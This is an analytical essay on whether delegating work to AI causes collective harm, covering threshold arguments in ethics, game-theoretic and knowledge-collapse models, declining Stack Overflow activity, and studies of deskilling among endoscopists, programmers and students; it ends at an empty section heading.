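In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) argues that this excuse usually fails. In many cases most of the acts change nothing, but one triggers the harm. He imagines a butcher who orders a new crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Twenty-four customers out of 25 have no effect on the farm, and one causes it to raise and slaughter another 25 birds. A customer who doesn't know her place in the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths, so the expected effect of her purchase is one death.

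The accountants' case could work the same way. Suppose that the country's only accounting college will close if too few firms send juniors, and that its closure would cost the public 400 million euros. If a firm thinks each of the 4,000 withdrawals is equally likely to be the one that closes the college, it should expect its own withdrawal to do 100,000 euros of damage. A saving of 60,000 euros would be less than that expected damage. A saving of 150,000 euros would be more, and the 4,000 firms would then save 600 million euros together, which is more than the closure would cost. So the calculation for one firm gives the same answer as the calculation for all of them.

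In a reply that same year, Nefsky objected that expected consequences don't settle every case with a threshold. For example, if the college publishes its enrolment, has 3,900 students and needs only 1,000, the next firm to withdraw knows that it won't be the one that closes the college. She also disputed Kagan's claim that every case of this kind must contain a threshold somewhere. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a post on a philosophy blog, takes Kagan's side. It argues that the supposed counterexamples are misdescribed, and that either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few make a large one, with much the same expected harm either way.

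This answer is more convincing for accountants than for torturers. Kagan finds it hard to believe that a pain can grow while feeling the same, but he leaves room for imperceptible losses of other goods. With one fewer accountant, slightly more errors go undetected on average, and these can cost people money without anyone noticing. So the firm's claim that it made no difference is probably false. It made a very small difference, spread over many people.

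If the claim were true, it would be hard to blame the firm. Parfit proposed that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Nefsky asks why an act that changes nothing should count as part of the set. The philosopher Christopher Kutz ties responsibility to taking part in a joint project, but the accounting firms have none. Each is just cutting its own costs, and Kutz calls the harm from such behaviour unstructured. Another idea is to hold each firm responsible for a 4,000th of the damage. Kagan rejects dividing up harm this way because a firm's share has no connection with what would have happened had the firm kept training.

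Feinberg's definition of accumulative harm avoids part of the difficulty. As Kernohan reports it in *Rights against Polluters* (1995), the definition requires only that each act be insufficient by itself to cause the harm. An act can be insufficient and still contribute, so it covers the accountants whether or not one firm makes a difference.

This leaves open who may complain. Kernohan thinks the language of rights works well when pollution has a single source, but the leading theories of rights cannot justify protecting people when the harm is both public and accumulative. A client whose accounts contain an undetected error would have the same trouble, since she can hardly claim that a particular firm violated her rights by not training a junior ten years earlier.

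### A game with a hundred firms

Firms may delegate even when they know it does some harm. Imagine 100 firms, each of which gains 10 by delegating a task to software. Each delegation also costs every firm 0.3, including the one that delegates, perhaps because the pool of trained people they all recruit from shrinks. A firm that delegates is therefore 9.7 better off than if it had not, whatever the other 99 do.

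| Firms that delegate | Result for each of them | Result for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.7 | −0.3 |
| 33 | +0.1 | −9.9 |
| 34 | −0.2 | −10.2 |
| 100 | −20 | none left |

When all 100 firms have delegated, each has gained 10 and lost 30. They would all prefer to go back to the start, but none of them can get there alone, since a firm that reversed its decision would drop from −20 to −29.7. The problem is hard to see in time because, until the 34th firm delegates, every firm that has delegated is better off than it was at the start.

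If each delegation costs every firm 0.05 instead of 0.3, each firm still gains by delegating, whatever the others do. All 100 firms still delegate, but each now ends up 5 ahead. The externality remains, since every firm imposes a cost on 99 others, but the gains exceed it. The break-even point is a cost of 0.1 per firm, at which each delegation destroys exactly as much as it creates. Someone who claims that society loses by delegation therefore has to show that its side effects on other people are larger than its benefits, not just that they exist.

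Even at a cost of 0.3, a ban would be a mistake if firms differ in how much they gain from delegating. A firm that gains 40 adds more than the 30 it costs everyone. A government could instead charge each delegating firm 29.7, the cost it imposes on the others. Only firms that gain 30 or more would then delegate. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) recommends a similar tax on AI use, which would rise as people rely more on AI relative to their own abilities. The paper is a preliminary theoretical draft and does not estimate the costs.

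Meng also describes an effect missing from the game, in which customers and employers expect more output as average AI use rises, and a firm that holds back falls behind. A firm may then delegate only because its rivals have. This arms race adds to the pressure to delegate, but it might also make an agreement to hold back easier to keep. In the 100-firm game, any firm that breaks such an agreement gains 9.7. If instead a firm gains from delegating only once others have started, no firm has a reason to break the agreement first.

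### How shared knowledge could run down

The cost of 0.3 in the game is an assumption. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) shows mathematically how such a cost could arise and grow until it outweighs the benefits. It is a working paper and has not been peer reviewed.

Acemoglu and colleagues begin by observing that a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. A doctor has to know how a disease works, which is general knowledge that every doctor can use, and what this patient's symptoms are, which is specific to the context. The two are complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other. They assume an extreme case in which knowing the symptoms is worth nothing to someone who knows no medicine, although medical knowledge alone may do a little good.

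People acquire both kinds of knowledge through the same effort. A software engineer who tracks down a rare fault gets her own system running again, which is her private return. She also learns something general that would help other engineers if she wrote it up. In the model, the community pools these contributions, and later generations inherit the result. But each person's contribution to the pool is too small to benefit her, so she ignores this positive externality when she decides how hard to work.

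An AI agent advises a person on a particular case. The better the advice, the less she gains from working the case out herself, so AI advice is a substitute for effort. General knowledge makes her effort more worthwhile, since the more medicine a doctor knows, the more she learns from examining a patient. In the basic version of the model, AI affects the shared stock of general knowledge only by changing how much effort people make.

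The stock of general knowledge, $X$, is the precision of the community's shared beliefs (the inverse of their variance). From one generation to the next it follows the rule

$$\frac{1}{X_{\text{next}}} = \frac{1}{X + \lambda I e} + \Sigma^2$$

Here $e$ is each person's effort, $I$ is the number of people who pool what they learn, and $\lambda$ is the amount of general knowledge that a unit of effort yields. $\Sigma^2$ measures how much the world changes between generations, which makes old knowledge less useful, as when new diseases appear or banks invent new financial products.

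As an invented example, suppose the stock is 4, each generation's effort adds 1, and $\Sigma^2$ is 0.05. Then 1/5 + 0.05 = 0.25, so the next generation again inherits a stock of 1/0.25 = 4. If good AI advice halves the effort, the next generation inherits about 3.7, and if effort stayed at that level, the stock would settle at about 2.9. In the model, however, effort falls again, because working a case out for oneself brings less benefit when there is less general knowledge, and the stock shrinks further.

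Whether the decline stops depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when its marginal return falls by one percent. The critical value is 4. Suppose a community has a small stock and makes just enough effort to maintain it, and the stock then drops to a quarter of its size. The effort needed to maintain a small stock is roughly proportional to the square of the stock, so the community now needs only a sixteenth of its former effort. The return to effort is roughly proportional to the square root of the stock, so it halves. If the elasticity is 2, effort falls to a quarter of its former level, which is more than the community needs, and the stock recovers. If the elasticity is 6, effort falls to a sixty-fourth, which is too little, and the stock keeps shrinking.

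When the elasticity is below 4, any community with some general knowledge settles at a single high, stable level of it. More accurate AI lowers that level but cannot create a trap.

With an elasticity above 4, there can be two stable outcomes, one with a high stock of general knowledge and one with none, and a tipping point between them. A community that starts above the tipping point moves to the high level, and one that starts below it eventually loses its general knowledge. As AI gets more accurate, the tipping point rises and the high level falls, until they meet at a critical accuracy and disappear. Beyond that accuracy, every community ends up with no general knowledge, however much it had at the start. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse. The AI's advice is still accurate after the collapse, but it is useless because nobody has the general knowledge needed to apply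 it.

### Why more accurate advice can lower welfare

Nobody in this model makes a mistake. The people alive when AI improves are better off because they make better decisions with less effort. Later generations are worse off because they inherit less.

As AI becomes more accurate, long-run welfare can rise at first but eventually falls, because extra accuracy helps less when the advice is already good, and each further loss of general knowledge hurts more as that knowledge gets scarcer. Under a technical condition on how much people know about their own case from the outset, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this happens at low elasticities of effort too. There is no trap below an elasticity of 4, but long-run welfare still shrinks towards zero as accuracy increases without limit. The objection that effort is probably not that elastic therefore applies to the trap but not to this decline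 in welfare.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose that, where collapse is possible, a regulator should limit the accuracy of AI advice by adding noise to it. If the stock of general knowledge has fallen too low, the regulator first suppresses all advice so that people have to learn for themselves again. Once the stock has recovered, the regulator allows advice up to the accuracy that maximizes long-run welfare.

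The proof that this policy is optimal uses average welfare over an unlimited future to rank policies. No finite period affects that average, so a suppression phase of twenty or even two hundred years makes no difference to the ranking, though it would surely matter to the patients who went without good advice in those years.

A regulator could also easily miss the target. In very large communities, the best accuracy is a fixed fraction of the accuracy at which knowledge collapses. The formula puts that fraction above 80% whenever collapse is possible, so a regulator who aimed for the best accuracy and overshot by a quarter would cause a collapse. Even so, Acemoglu and colleagues find it reassuring that the two levels stay apart.

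There are political obstacles as well. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out that no developer wants to make its own product worse, and that one country's restraint would mostly help its competitors. Accuracy is also hard to define in a rule, because a system can be accurate in some respects and not in others. They think limits within single professions are more realistic, since several professions already regulate how their members give advice.

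They prefer the model's other remedy, better pooling of what people learn. In the model, this always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely, but the protection grows slowly. In very large communities, squaring the number of people who share their knowledge only doubles the accuracy at which collapse sets in. How the pooling is done also matters. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that collect people's beliefs and feed a summary back to them. Systems trained on local or topic-specific data improve learning, but replacing them with one global system makes learning worse in at least one respect. A single chatbot that everybody consults may therefore be a poor way to pool knowledge.

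### Objections to the model

The predicted collapse depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured. A value above 4 means that people cut their effort by more than 4% for each 1% fall in the return to effort, which is a strong response. Kallel and El Louadi doubt that doctors, lawyers and engineers would respond this way, because licensing rules, liability and reputation keep them learning. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where years of compulsory training set a minimum level of effort. Anyone estimating the elasticity will need to be careful about definitions, because Kallel and El Louadi define it as the response of effort to the accuracy of AI, whereas the threshold of 4 applies to the response of effort to its return.

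A second objection is that AI can create general knowledge itself. Kallel and El Louadi mention AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are now available to every biologist. They express the point in simplified equations of their own, which they describe as a heuristic and not as a restatement of the original model:

$$G' = (1-\delta)G + \lambda e + \gamma A$$

The stock of general knowledge $G$ loses a share $\delta$ each period and gains $\lambda e$ from human effort and $\gamma A$ from AI. If a tenth of the stock becomes obsolete each period and people add 0.08, the stock stays at 0.8. If people halve their contribution and AI adds nothing, the stock eventually falls to 0.4. If AI adds the missing 0.04, the stock stays at 0.8.

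The simplification helps with this point but misleads on another. Kallel and El Louadi write that the critical accuracy rises when knowledge becomes obsolete faster and falls when effort yields more public knowledge. This seems backwards. A community whose effort yields more public knowledge should be able to tolerate more accurate AI, as the original model implies.

Acemoglu and colleagues had anticipated much of the objection. In one extension of their model, AI produces a steady flow of general knowledge without human help, as it can in mathematics or games, where a computer can check the results. General knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate advice still reduces it. In another extension, more accurate AI also makes the community better at pooling what people learn. This covers Kallel and El Louadi's example of an assistant that helps a clinician turn a difficult case into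 a published report. Effort falls exponentially as accuracy rises, so the pessimistic result still holds unless pooling grows exponentially at a higher rate.

These extensions do not fully answer the objection, because in them the flow of machine-made knowledge stays fixed as the systems get better. If the same progress that improves an agent's advice also speeds up its discoveries, the stock of knowledge might grow while human effort shrinks. That is most plausible in fields where a computer can verify a result and least plausible where checking takes years, as with the long-term effects of a treatment.

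Kallel and El Louadi also ask what people do with the effort they save. In the model, that effort disappears, but a programmer who no longer has to hunt for routine faults may turn to harder problems and publish the solutions. In field studies, workers with AI assistance have finished more or better work, but these studies measured private productivity, not whether anyone contributed more to public knowledge.

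Acemoglu and colleagues come closest to this in an extension where public contributions depend less tightly on private effort. If halving private effort reduces the public contribution by only about 30%, for example, collapse requires an elasticity above 8 instead of 4. If public contributions don't depend on private effort at all, the trap disappears. That could describe a field where a few enthusiasts write the manuals regardless of what everyone else does. But the extension has no second task to which people could move their effort, so the question of redeployment remains open.

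The model also assumes that everyone is alike, but people differ. Kallel and El Louadi think that the result for a whole economy depends on how elasticities vary between occupations, and an average could hide both an occupation that is close to collapse and one that is in no danger. Differences between individuals might matter too. In Meng's draft, the most capable people gain most from AI, so they use it most intensively and eventually have less unaided ability than people who were weaker at the start. This reversal depends on the assumption that the benefit of AI is proportional to a person's own ability, but in customer support, an AI assistant helped mainly the less experienced workers.

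Kallel and El Louadi note that people have had such fears before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make learners forgetful, and later generations worried about printing and the internet. Society coped each time, which is some reason to doubt the current fears. Kallel and El Louadi do not find it decisive, because the earlier inventions mostly stored and transmitted what people had worked out, whereas an AI agent can work things out itself.

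### What happened on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions and anyone can read the answers for free, comes close to the shared stock in the model. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, programmers could get a private answer within seconds. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared the site with similar platforms and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Kallel and El Louadi report that this comparison showed the number of questions falling by about a quarter within six months. Activity has since fallen further, to levels last seen years earlier.

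The comparison with other platforms makes it likely that ChatGPT caused much of the early fall. Acemoglu and colleagues mention a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less on the topics that ChatGPT covers well. This evidence gives some support to the first step of the model, in which people contribute less in public when AI answers their private questions. It doesn't show whether individuals lose skill, because a programmer can stop posting without getting worse at programming.

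It is much less clear that knowledge has been lost. Programmers still run into problems and solve them, but they may now do so in private chats with an AI system, in company wikis or in messages to colleagues. Kallel and El Louadi note that a count of public questions would fall the same way whether the knowledge had vanished or only moved. Some of the missing questions may also have been unnecessary repeats.

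Moving knowledge out of public archives can also cause harm. An explanation in a company wiki helps only that company's staff. A solution in a chat with an AI system may reach other people if the developer trains its next model on the conversation, but they would then get it from the developer instead of a public archive. The total amount of knowledge could stay the same while the part open to everyone shrinks. A self-taught programmer without access to the wiki or the AI system would be worse off, and her loss would be hard to find in any statistic about the industry's output.

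The fall of a quarter in activity also leaves the elasticity unknown, because we don't know how much less posting a question was worth to programmers. If ChatGPT reduced the benefit of posting by 5%, they responded very strongly, with an elasticity above 4. If it reduced the benefit by half, they hardly responded, with an elasticity below 1.

### When the shared resource is the AI itself

Kallel and El Louadi describe a further step in the decline, in which the loss of general knowledge also makes the AI's advice less reliable. They call this the most distinctive prediction of the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, but it is not in that model's equations, where the accuracy of AI is a fixed number. Declining AI quality is the central idea of a different model, presented in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026).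 It starts from experiments in which researchers trained AI models on the output of earlier models and got less varied and less accurate results, an effect known as model collapse. If AI-made text fills the internet and developers train on it, everyone who publishes such text slightly lowers the quality of future systems for everybody else.

In the game, people work in pairs and share the benefits equally. Each person can do her part herself, hand it to an AI system or do nothing. Using AI takes less effort than doing the work herself. At first the AI's work is as good as a person's, but it gets worse as more people use it. Over time people copy whoever is doing better.

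In their illustrative example, a person's work is worth 4.5 to the pair and takes her effort worth 2, so when everyone works by hand, each ends up with 2.5. Handing the work to AI takes only 1.5, so people start to switch. If the quality of AI falls steeply as more people use it, they stop switching when half of them use it and its work is worth only 3.5. Everyone then ends up with 2.25, whichever method they use.

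Baumann and colleagues prove that this kind of outcome is always worse than having no AI. A person who still works by hand does the same work with the same effort as before, but her partner now sometimes contributes less, so she is worse off. People who use AI can't be better off than she is, because otherwise more people would have switched to it.

The result does not hold for every task. Baumann and colleagues sort tasks by whether people would do them without AI and by how steeply quality falls with use. Their illustrative values give the following results for the four combinations.

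| Example of a task | Would people do it without AI? | Fall in quality | Welfare without AI | Welfare with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing meetings | No | Slight | 0 | 1.6 |
| Documenting software code | No | Steep | 0 | 0.38 |
| Supporting medical diagnosis | Yes | Slight | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Journalism | Yes | Steep | 2.5 | 2.25 |

The numbers are not measurements of these tasks. They show that AI helps wherever people would otherwise do nothing, even if quality falls steeply. For work that people would do anyway, the result depends on whether the effort saved outweighs the quality lost. In the diagnosis example, doubling the loss in quality would turn the gain of 0.1 into a loss of 0.3.

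Baumann and colleagues write that individually rational adoption will "assuredly and profoundly" reduce collective welfare unless someone intervenes. This is far too confident, because their model has no technical progress, so the quality of AI can only fall as people use it. Developers can filter AI-made text out of their training data, keep older human text and improve their methods. If these measures keep the fall in quality slight, the theorem no longer applies. Baumann and colleagues themselves recommend filtering and labelling, among other remedies, though they think the cost will deter developers unless governments require them.

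Their model also suggests how useful delegation could lead to harmful delegation. People who let AI transcribe their meetings may get used to it and then let it write their articles too. In the extreme version, everyone has to use the same method for both tasks. Over a certain range, the overall loss then grows as people spend more time on the routine task, even though using AI for that task alone is clearly beneficial. Weaker habits give similar results. An employer who tested AI on one task at a time would miss this, because the harm occurs in a task that staff would not have given to AI if they weren't already using it for another.

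## Loss of human skill and judgement

In the knowledge-collapse model, people learn less when AI gives them good advice. Since 2025, researchers have published tests of this assumption on doctors, programmers and schoolchildren, with mixed results. The results are easier to compare if we separate three effects that delegating can have on people.

A hospital pharmacist has let software check for dangerous drug combinations for fifteen years, and her skill has decayed so much that she no longer remembers which drugs to keep apart. Her young colleague never learned the combinations, because the software was already in use when he started. Their manager still knows them by heart but has stopped exercising judgement, and approves a prescription without thinking because no warning appeared on the screen.

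All three could let the same dangerous prescription through, but the remedies differ. A refresher course may restore a decayed skill. The young colleague needs all the training he missed, and the people who could teach him may have retired. The manager could do better immediately, simply by paying attention.

### Control rooms and cockpits

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mostly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, leave the rest to operators, and expect them to step in when the automation fails. Operators therefore have to handle the hardest moments without the routine practice that would have prepared them. As Lovett (2026) summarises it in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, automation increases the need for skill while reducing the opportunity to develop it. Bainbridge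 also saw that the first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, and that their successors would lack this experience.

Airline pilots can lose skills when they rely on automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out what to do next and noticing that an instrument had failed. The US Federal Aviation Administration had advised airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often.

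*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team. A group of accountants had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Endoscopists in Poland, Norway and Japan

Researchers can measure a doctor's skill at colonoscopy unusually well. The doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one, and a higher rate is associated with fewer cancers later. AI systems can now analyse the video as she works and mark possible growths.

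*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 27.6 years. In late 2021 the centres installed an AI system that was on some days and off others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the installation and the three months after it. The doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for this fall of 6.0 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though the size of the fall is uncertain.

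It is harder to say whether AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues still found the fall after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. But busy doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

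The fall was also uneven. The detection rate of the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the missing detections. The 14 men's rate fell by only 2.9 points, which could be chance. An exceptionally high rate in one period often drops in the next for no particular reason, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the large falls at the centres that started with the highest rates.

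The detection rate on days when the AI was on was 25.3%, which is puzzling because it was lower than the rate without AI a few months earlier, though the difference was not statistically significant. The doctors' own performance may have dropped so far that AI could not make up for it. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, in which case some of the fall in unaided detection was not due to a loss of skill. The number of advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) per examination did not change.

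If AI did cause the fall, three months was probably too short for the doctors to forget skills they had practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI help become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI. The doctors may therefore have kept their skill but used it less, although the study's title refers to "deskilling".

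*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only this study. Two other studies of colonoscopy did not find it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) It counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

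| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI clearly helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. This is reassuring, but for the experienced doctors the confidence interval includes a fall of about five points. The trial also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding small ones, which may be what happened in Poland.

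Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation for the difference. When the researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The effect may therefore fade once doctors no longer have AI to rely on.

Evidence from Japan makes this explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) covers three years at a centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms, so doctors there, as in Poland, worked both with and without AI. Across 4,712 examinations, half of them with AI, detection without AI did not decline. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that, of the 53 endoscopists, those who already had high detection rates continued to improve without AI, while the others stayed about the same. But doctors also gain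 experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a largely favourable commentary, notes that the study covered a single centre and that developers of the AI system were on the research team.

Taken together, these studies make a lasting loss of skill among endoscopists look unlikely so far. A temporary loss of attention remains possible.

### Learning with an AI assistant

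The evidence that novices learn less is stronger, because it comes from randomised experiments. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two small exercises in Trio, a Python library none of them had used. All could read instructions and search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

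Programmers who used the AI assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those who did not. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research, gives the average scores as 50% with AI and 67% without. The paper also gives the gap as 17%, although 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The typical programmer without AI had to resolve three errors during the exercises, while the typical programmer with AI encountered only one. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time.

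Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
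| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are very small, and people chose their own way of working, so the keenest learners may have asked the most questions and would have scored well anyway. The randomised comparison is more reliable, but a quiz after an hour's work can't show what happens over a career. The participants did not need Trio for their jobs, and the researchers had told them to work as fast as they could, which encourages delegation. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents leave people less to do, which is plausible but which they did not test.

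In two pilot studies, Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping a comparison group that didn't use AI. About 35% of the people assigned to work without it in the first pilot used it anyway, as did about 25% in the second, despite explicit warnings. Employers who want juniors to practise without AI may have the same difficulty.

A larger experiment found a similar loss among high-school students, and a way to avoid it. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes how Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 1,000 mathematics students to practise without AI, with an unrestricted chatbot, or with an AI tutor designed to make them work through the problem. The chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the students who had practised without AI, while the tutor group did about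 as well as them.

The tutor avoided the harm, but students who used it did far better in practice without doing significantly better in the exam. A school that judged either tool by practice scores would have greatly overestimated how much its students had learned. Lovett cites a similar result for adults from Wiles and colleagues, who found that AI help improved people's work during a training task but gave them no significant advantage when they later worked alone. They had learned less than their work during training suggested, though they had not lost any skill.

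Field data from 2026 do not yet show whether this is happening on a large scale. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) compares cohorts of learners and finds that newer cohorts practise in a way consistent with AI help. The analysis rules out two other explanations, differences in existing skill and a change of habits among established users, but does not establish that AI caused the shift. In a pilot analysis for *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), students scored much higher on assignments with AI available than in supervised exams without it. Assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so this gap could have existed before chatbots.

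### Workers who kept what they learned

Workers can also learn from AI. Tsipursky reports a study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an assistant that suggested replies during live conversations. The agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average, with larger gains among the newer and less skilled. When the assistant went down, agents who had used it kept part of their improvement, and there were signs that the less experienced had picked up ways of communicating from the best agents.

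This result comes from one type of work in one firm, and an outage is not a planned test of what somebody has learned. It should still count for as much as the school experiment, because it covers far more people than the study of programmers, and they were observed in their real jobs.

Tsipursky suggests the difference depends on what people do with the advice. A support agent who edits a suggested reply sees at once whether the customer is satisfied, and then handles the next case. A student who copies a solution gets no such feedback. The Trio results fit this idea, since the programmers who asked for explanations scored higher than those who took only the code. But no study has randomly varied the amount of feedback while keeping the rest of the job the same, so this idea remains a guess.

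### Experts who stop checking

People can also make worse decisions with AI without losing any skill. In an experiment with 758 management consultants, which Tsipursky also describes, those with AI worked faster and better on 18 tasks that suited it. The researchers also chose one problem that AI was likely to get wrong, and consultants with AI were less likely to solve it than those without. The consultants had not had time to forget how to analyse a business, but some apparently accepted a convincing answer instead of using what they knew.

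Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Merely expecting help may have a similar effect. Budzyń and colleagues cite a study in which mammogram readers detected fewer cancers when they expected AI support.

Lovett cites a survey in which 60% of employees said they were confident enough in AI output not to check it routinely. This may be sensible if the output is nearly always right and mistakes do little harm. An office worker who checks every AI summary of a meeting is wasting her time, but the pharmacist's manager has good reason to check, because one mistake could kill a patient.

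### When a lost skill no longer matters

Losing a skill to automation is not always harmful. Few people today can work out a square root by hand, but hardly anyone considers this a serious public harm, because calculators do the task and leave people more time for other mathematics.

The philosopher Andy Clark offers a deeper reason not to worry about losing skills to AI. In 1998 he and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with memory loss who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook and always carries it with him. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and so counts as part of his mind. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark applies this view to AI, arguing that people have always thought with the help of tools, so we should judge a person together with the tools she reliably uses. On this view, a test of a programmer's skill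 should let her use her AI assistant, just as a test of Otto's memory should let him use his notebook.

An unaided test score may not always be the true measure of a person's ability. If a programmer will have AI whenever she works, her employer and customers care mainly about what the two produce together. But the Polish doctors did not have AI every day, and the support agents had outages, so their unaided skill still mattered.

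Reliability is a bigger problem. People can use a calculator without being able to do the sum themselves because its answers are almost always right, but the consultants' AI gave a wrong answer that looked right. Lovett points out that people can learn to catch obvious mistakes, such as contradictions or nonsense, just by working with AI, but need deep knowledge of the subject to catch an answer that is plausible and wrong. For that part of the job, the expert's own knowledge makes the combination of person and tool competent.

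The knowledge people need therefore depends on how good the tool is. As AI makes fewer mistakes, more skills may become unnecessary, as calculating square roots by hand did. Lovett accepts that his argument assumes AI will continue to need human checking in important work. If it became fully reliable, he writes, the problem would be displaced workers instead of lost expertise.

### When too few people can take over

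If the Polish result held everywhere, doctors would find adenomas in 6,000 fewer patients for every 100,000 colonoscopies done without AI. The confidence interval runs from 1,600 to 10,500. This estimate assumes that AI caused the fall in detection, that other doctors would react like the 19 in the study, and that the effect lasts. Most of the missed adenomas would never become cancer.

The estimate also covers only examinations without AI. Suppose a country does 100,000 colonoscopies a year and AI is unavailable for 5% of them. Doctors would miss adenomas in 300 more patients in those 5,000 examinations. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points. With that increase, doctors would find adenomas in about 7,700 more patients in the other 95,000 examinations. AI would have to be unavailable for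 more than 57% of examinations before the losses exceeded the gains.

Budzyń and colleagues point out that the trials may overstate the benefit of AI, because the doctors working without it in the comparison groups may already have become less skilled through using it on other patients. If those doctors had lost the full six points, the real gain from AI would be only 2.1 points, and the losses would exceed the gains once AI was unavailable for more than 26% of examinations.

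Evidence from routine care also favours AI, though it is less rigorous. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, a news report from the American Gastroenterological Association, describes higher detection across hospitals for US veterans, but the researchers could not tell whether doctors found more of the dangerous growths. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, reports a conference study in which 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before it. Other improvements in care during those years could explain part of the difference.

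The 300 patients in the example suffer a collective harm, which the hospitals could reduce by inviting them back for another examination. A societal harm would arise if the country needed doctors to work without AI and too few still could.

Suppose a country has 500 endoscopists who can work to an acceptable standard without AI. During a long failure of the AI systems, it would need 300 of them: 200 for urgent cases, 60 to continue training newcomers, and 40 to check whether the repaired systems worked. If the number of capable doctors falls from 500 to 400, some patients are worse off, but the country can still do all three jobs. If the number falls from 310 to 290, the country can no longer do all three. The smaller loss does more damage to the public because everyone who might need a colonoscopy during a failure has lost some protection, including people who have never had one. As with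 the shared benefits system, nobody could detect this loss by examining one case at a time.

A shortage of trainers would be especially serious, because the country could not easily replace the doctors it had lost. The harm also depends on how quickly doctors recover their skills. If those who stop using AI soon return to their old detection rates, as Pedersen and colleagues think possible, the country has a reserve it can use at short notice. Building one could take as long as training a generation of doctors if the current generation never learned to work without AI.

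We cannot tell from an average detection rate how close a country is to such a shortage. A fall of six points might mean that every doctor has become slightly worse, or that a few can hardly work without help. The Polish study had too few examinations per doctor to show which had happened.

### Where future experts come from

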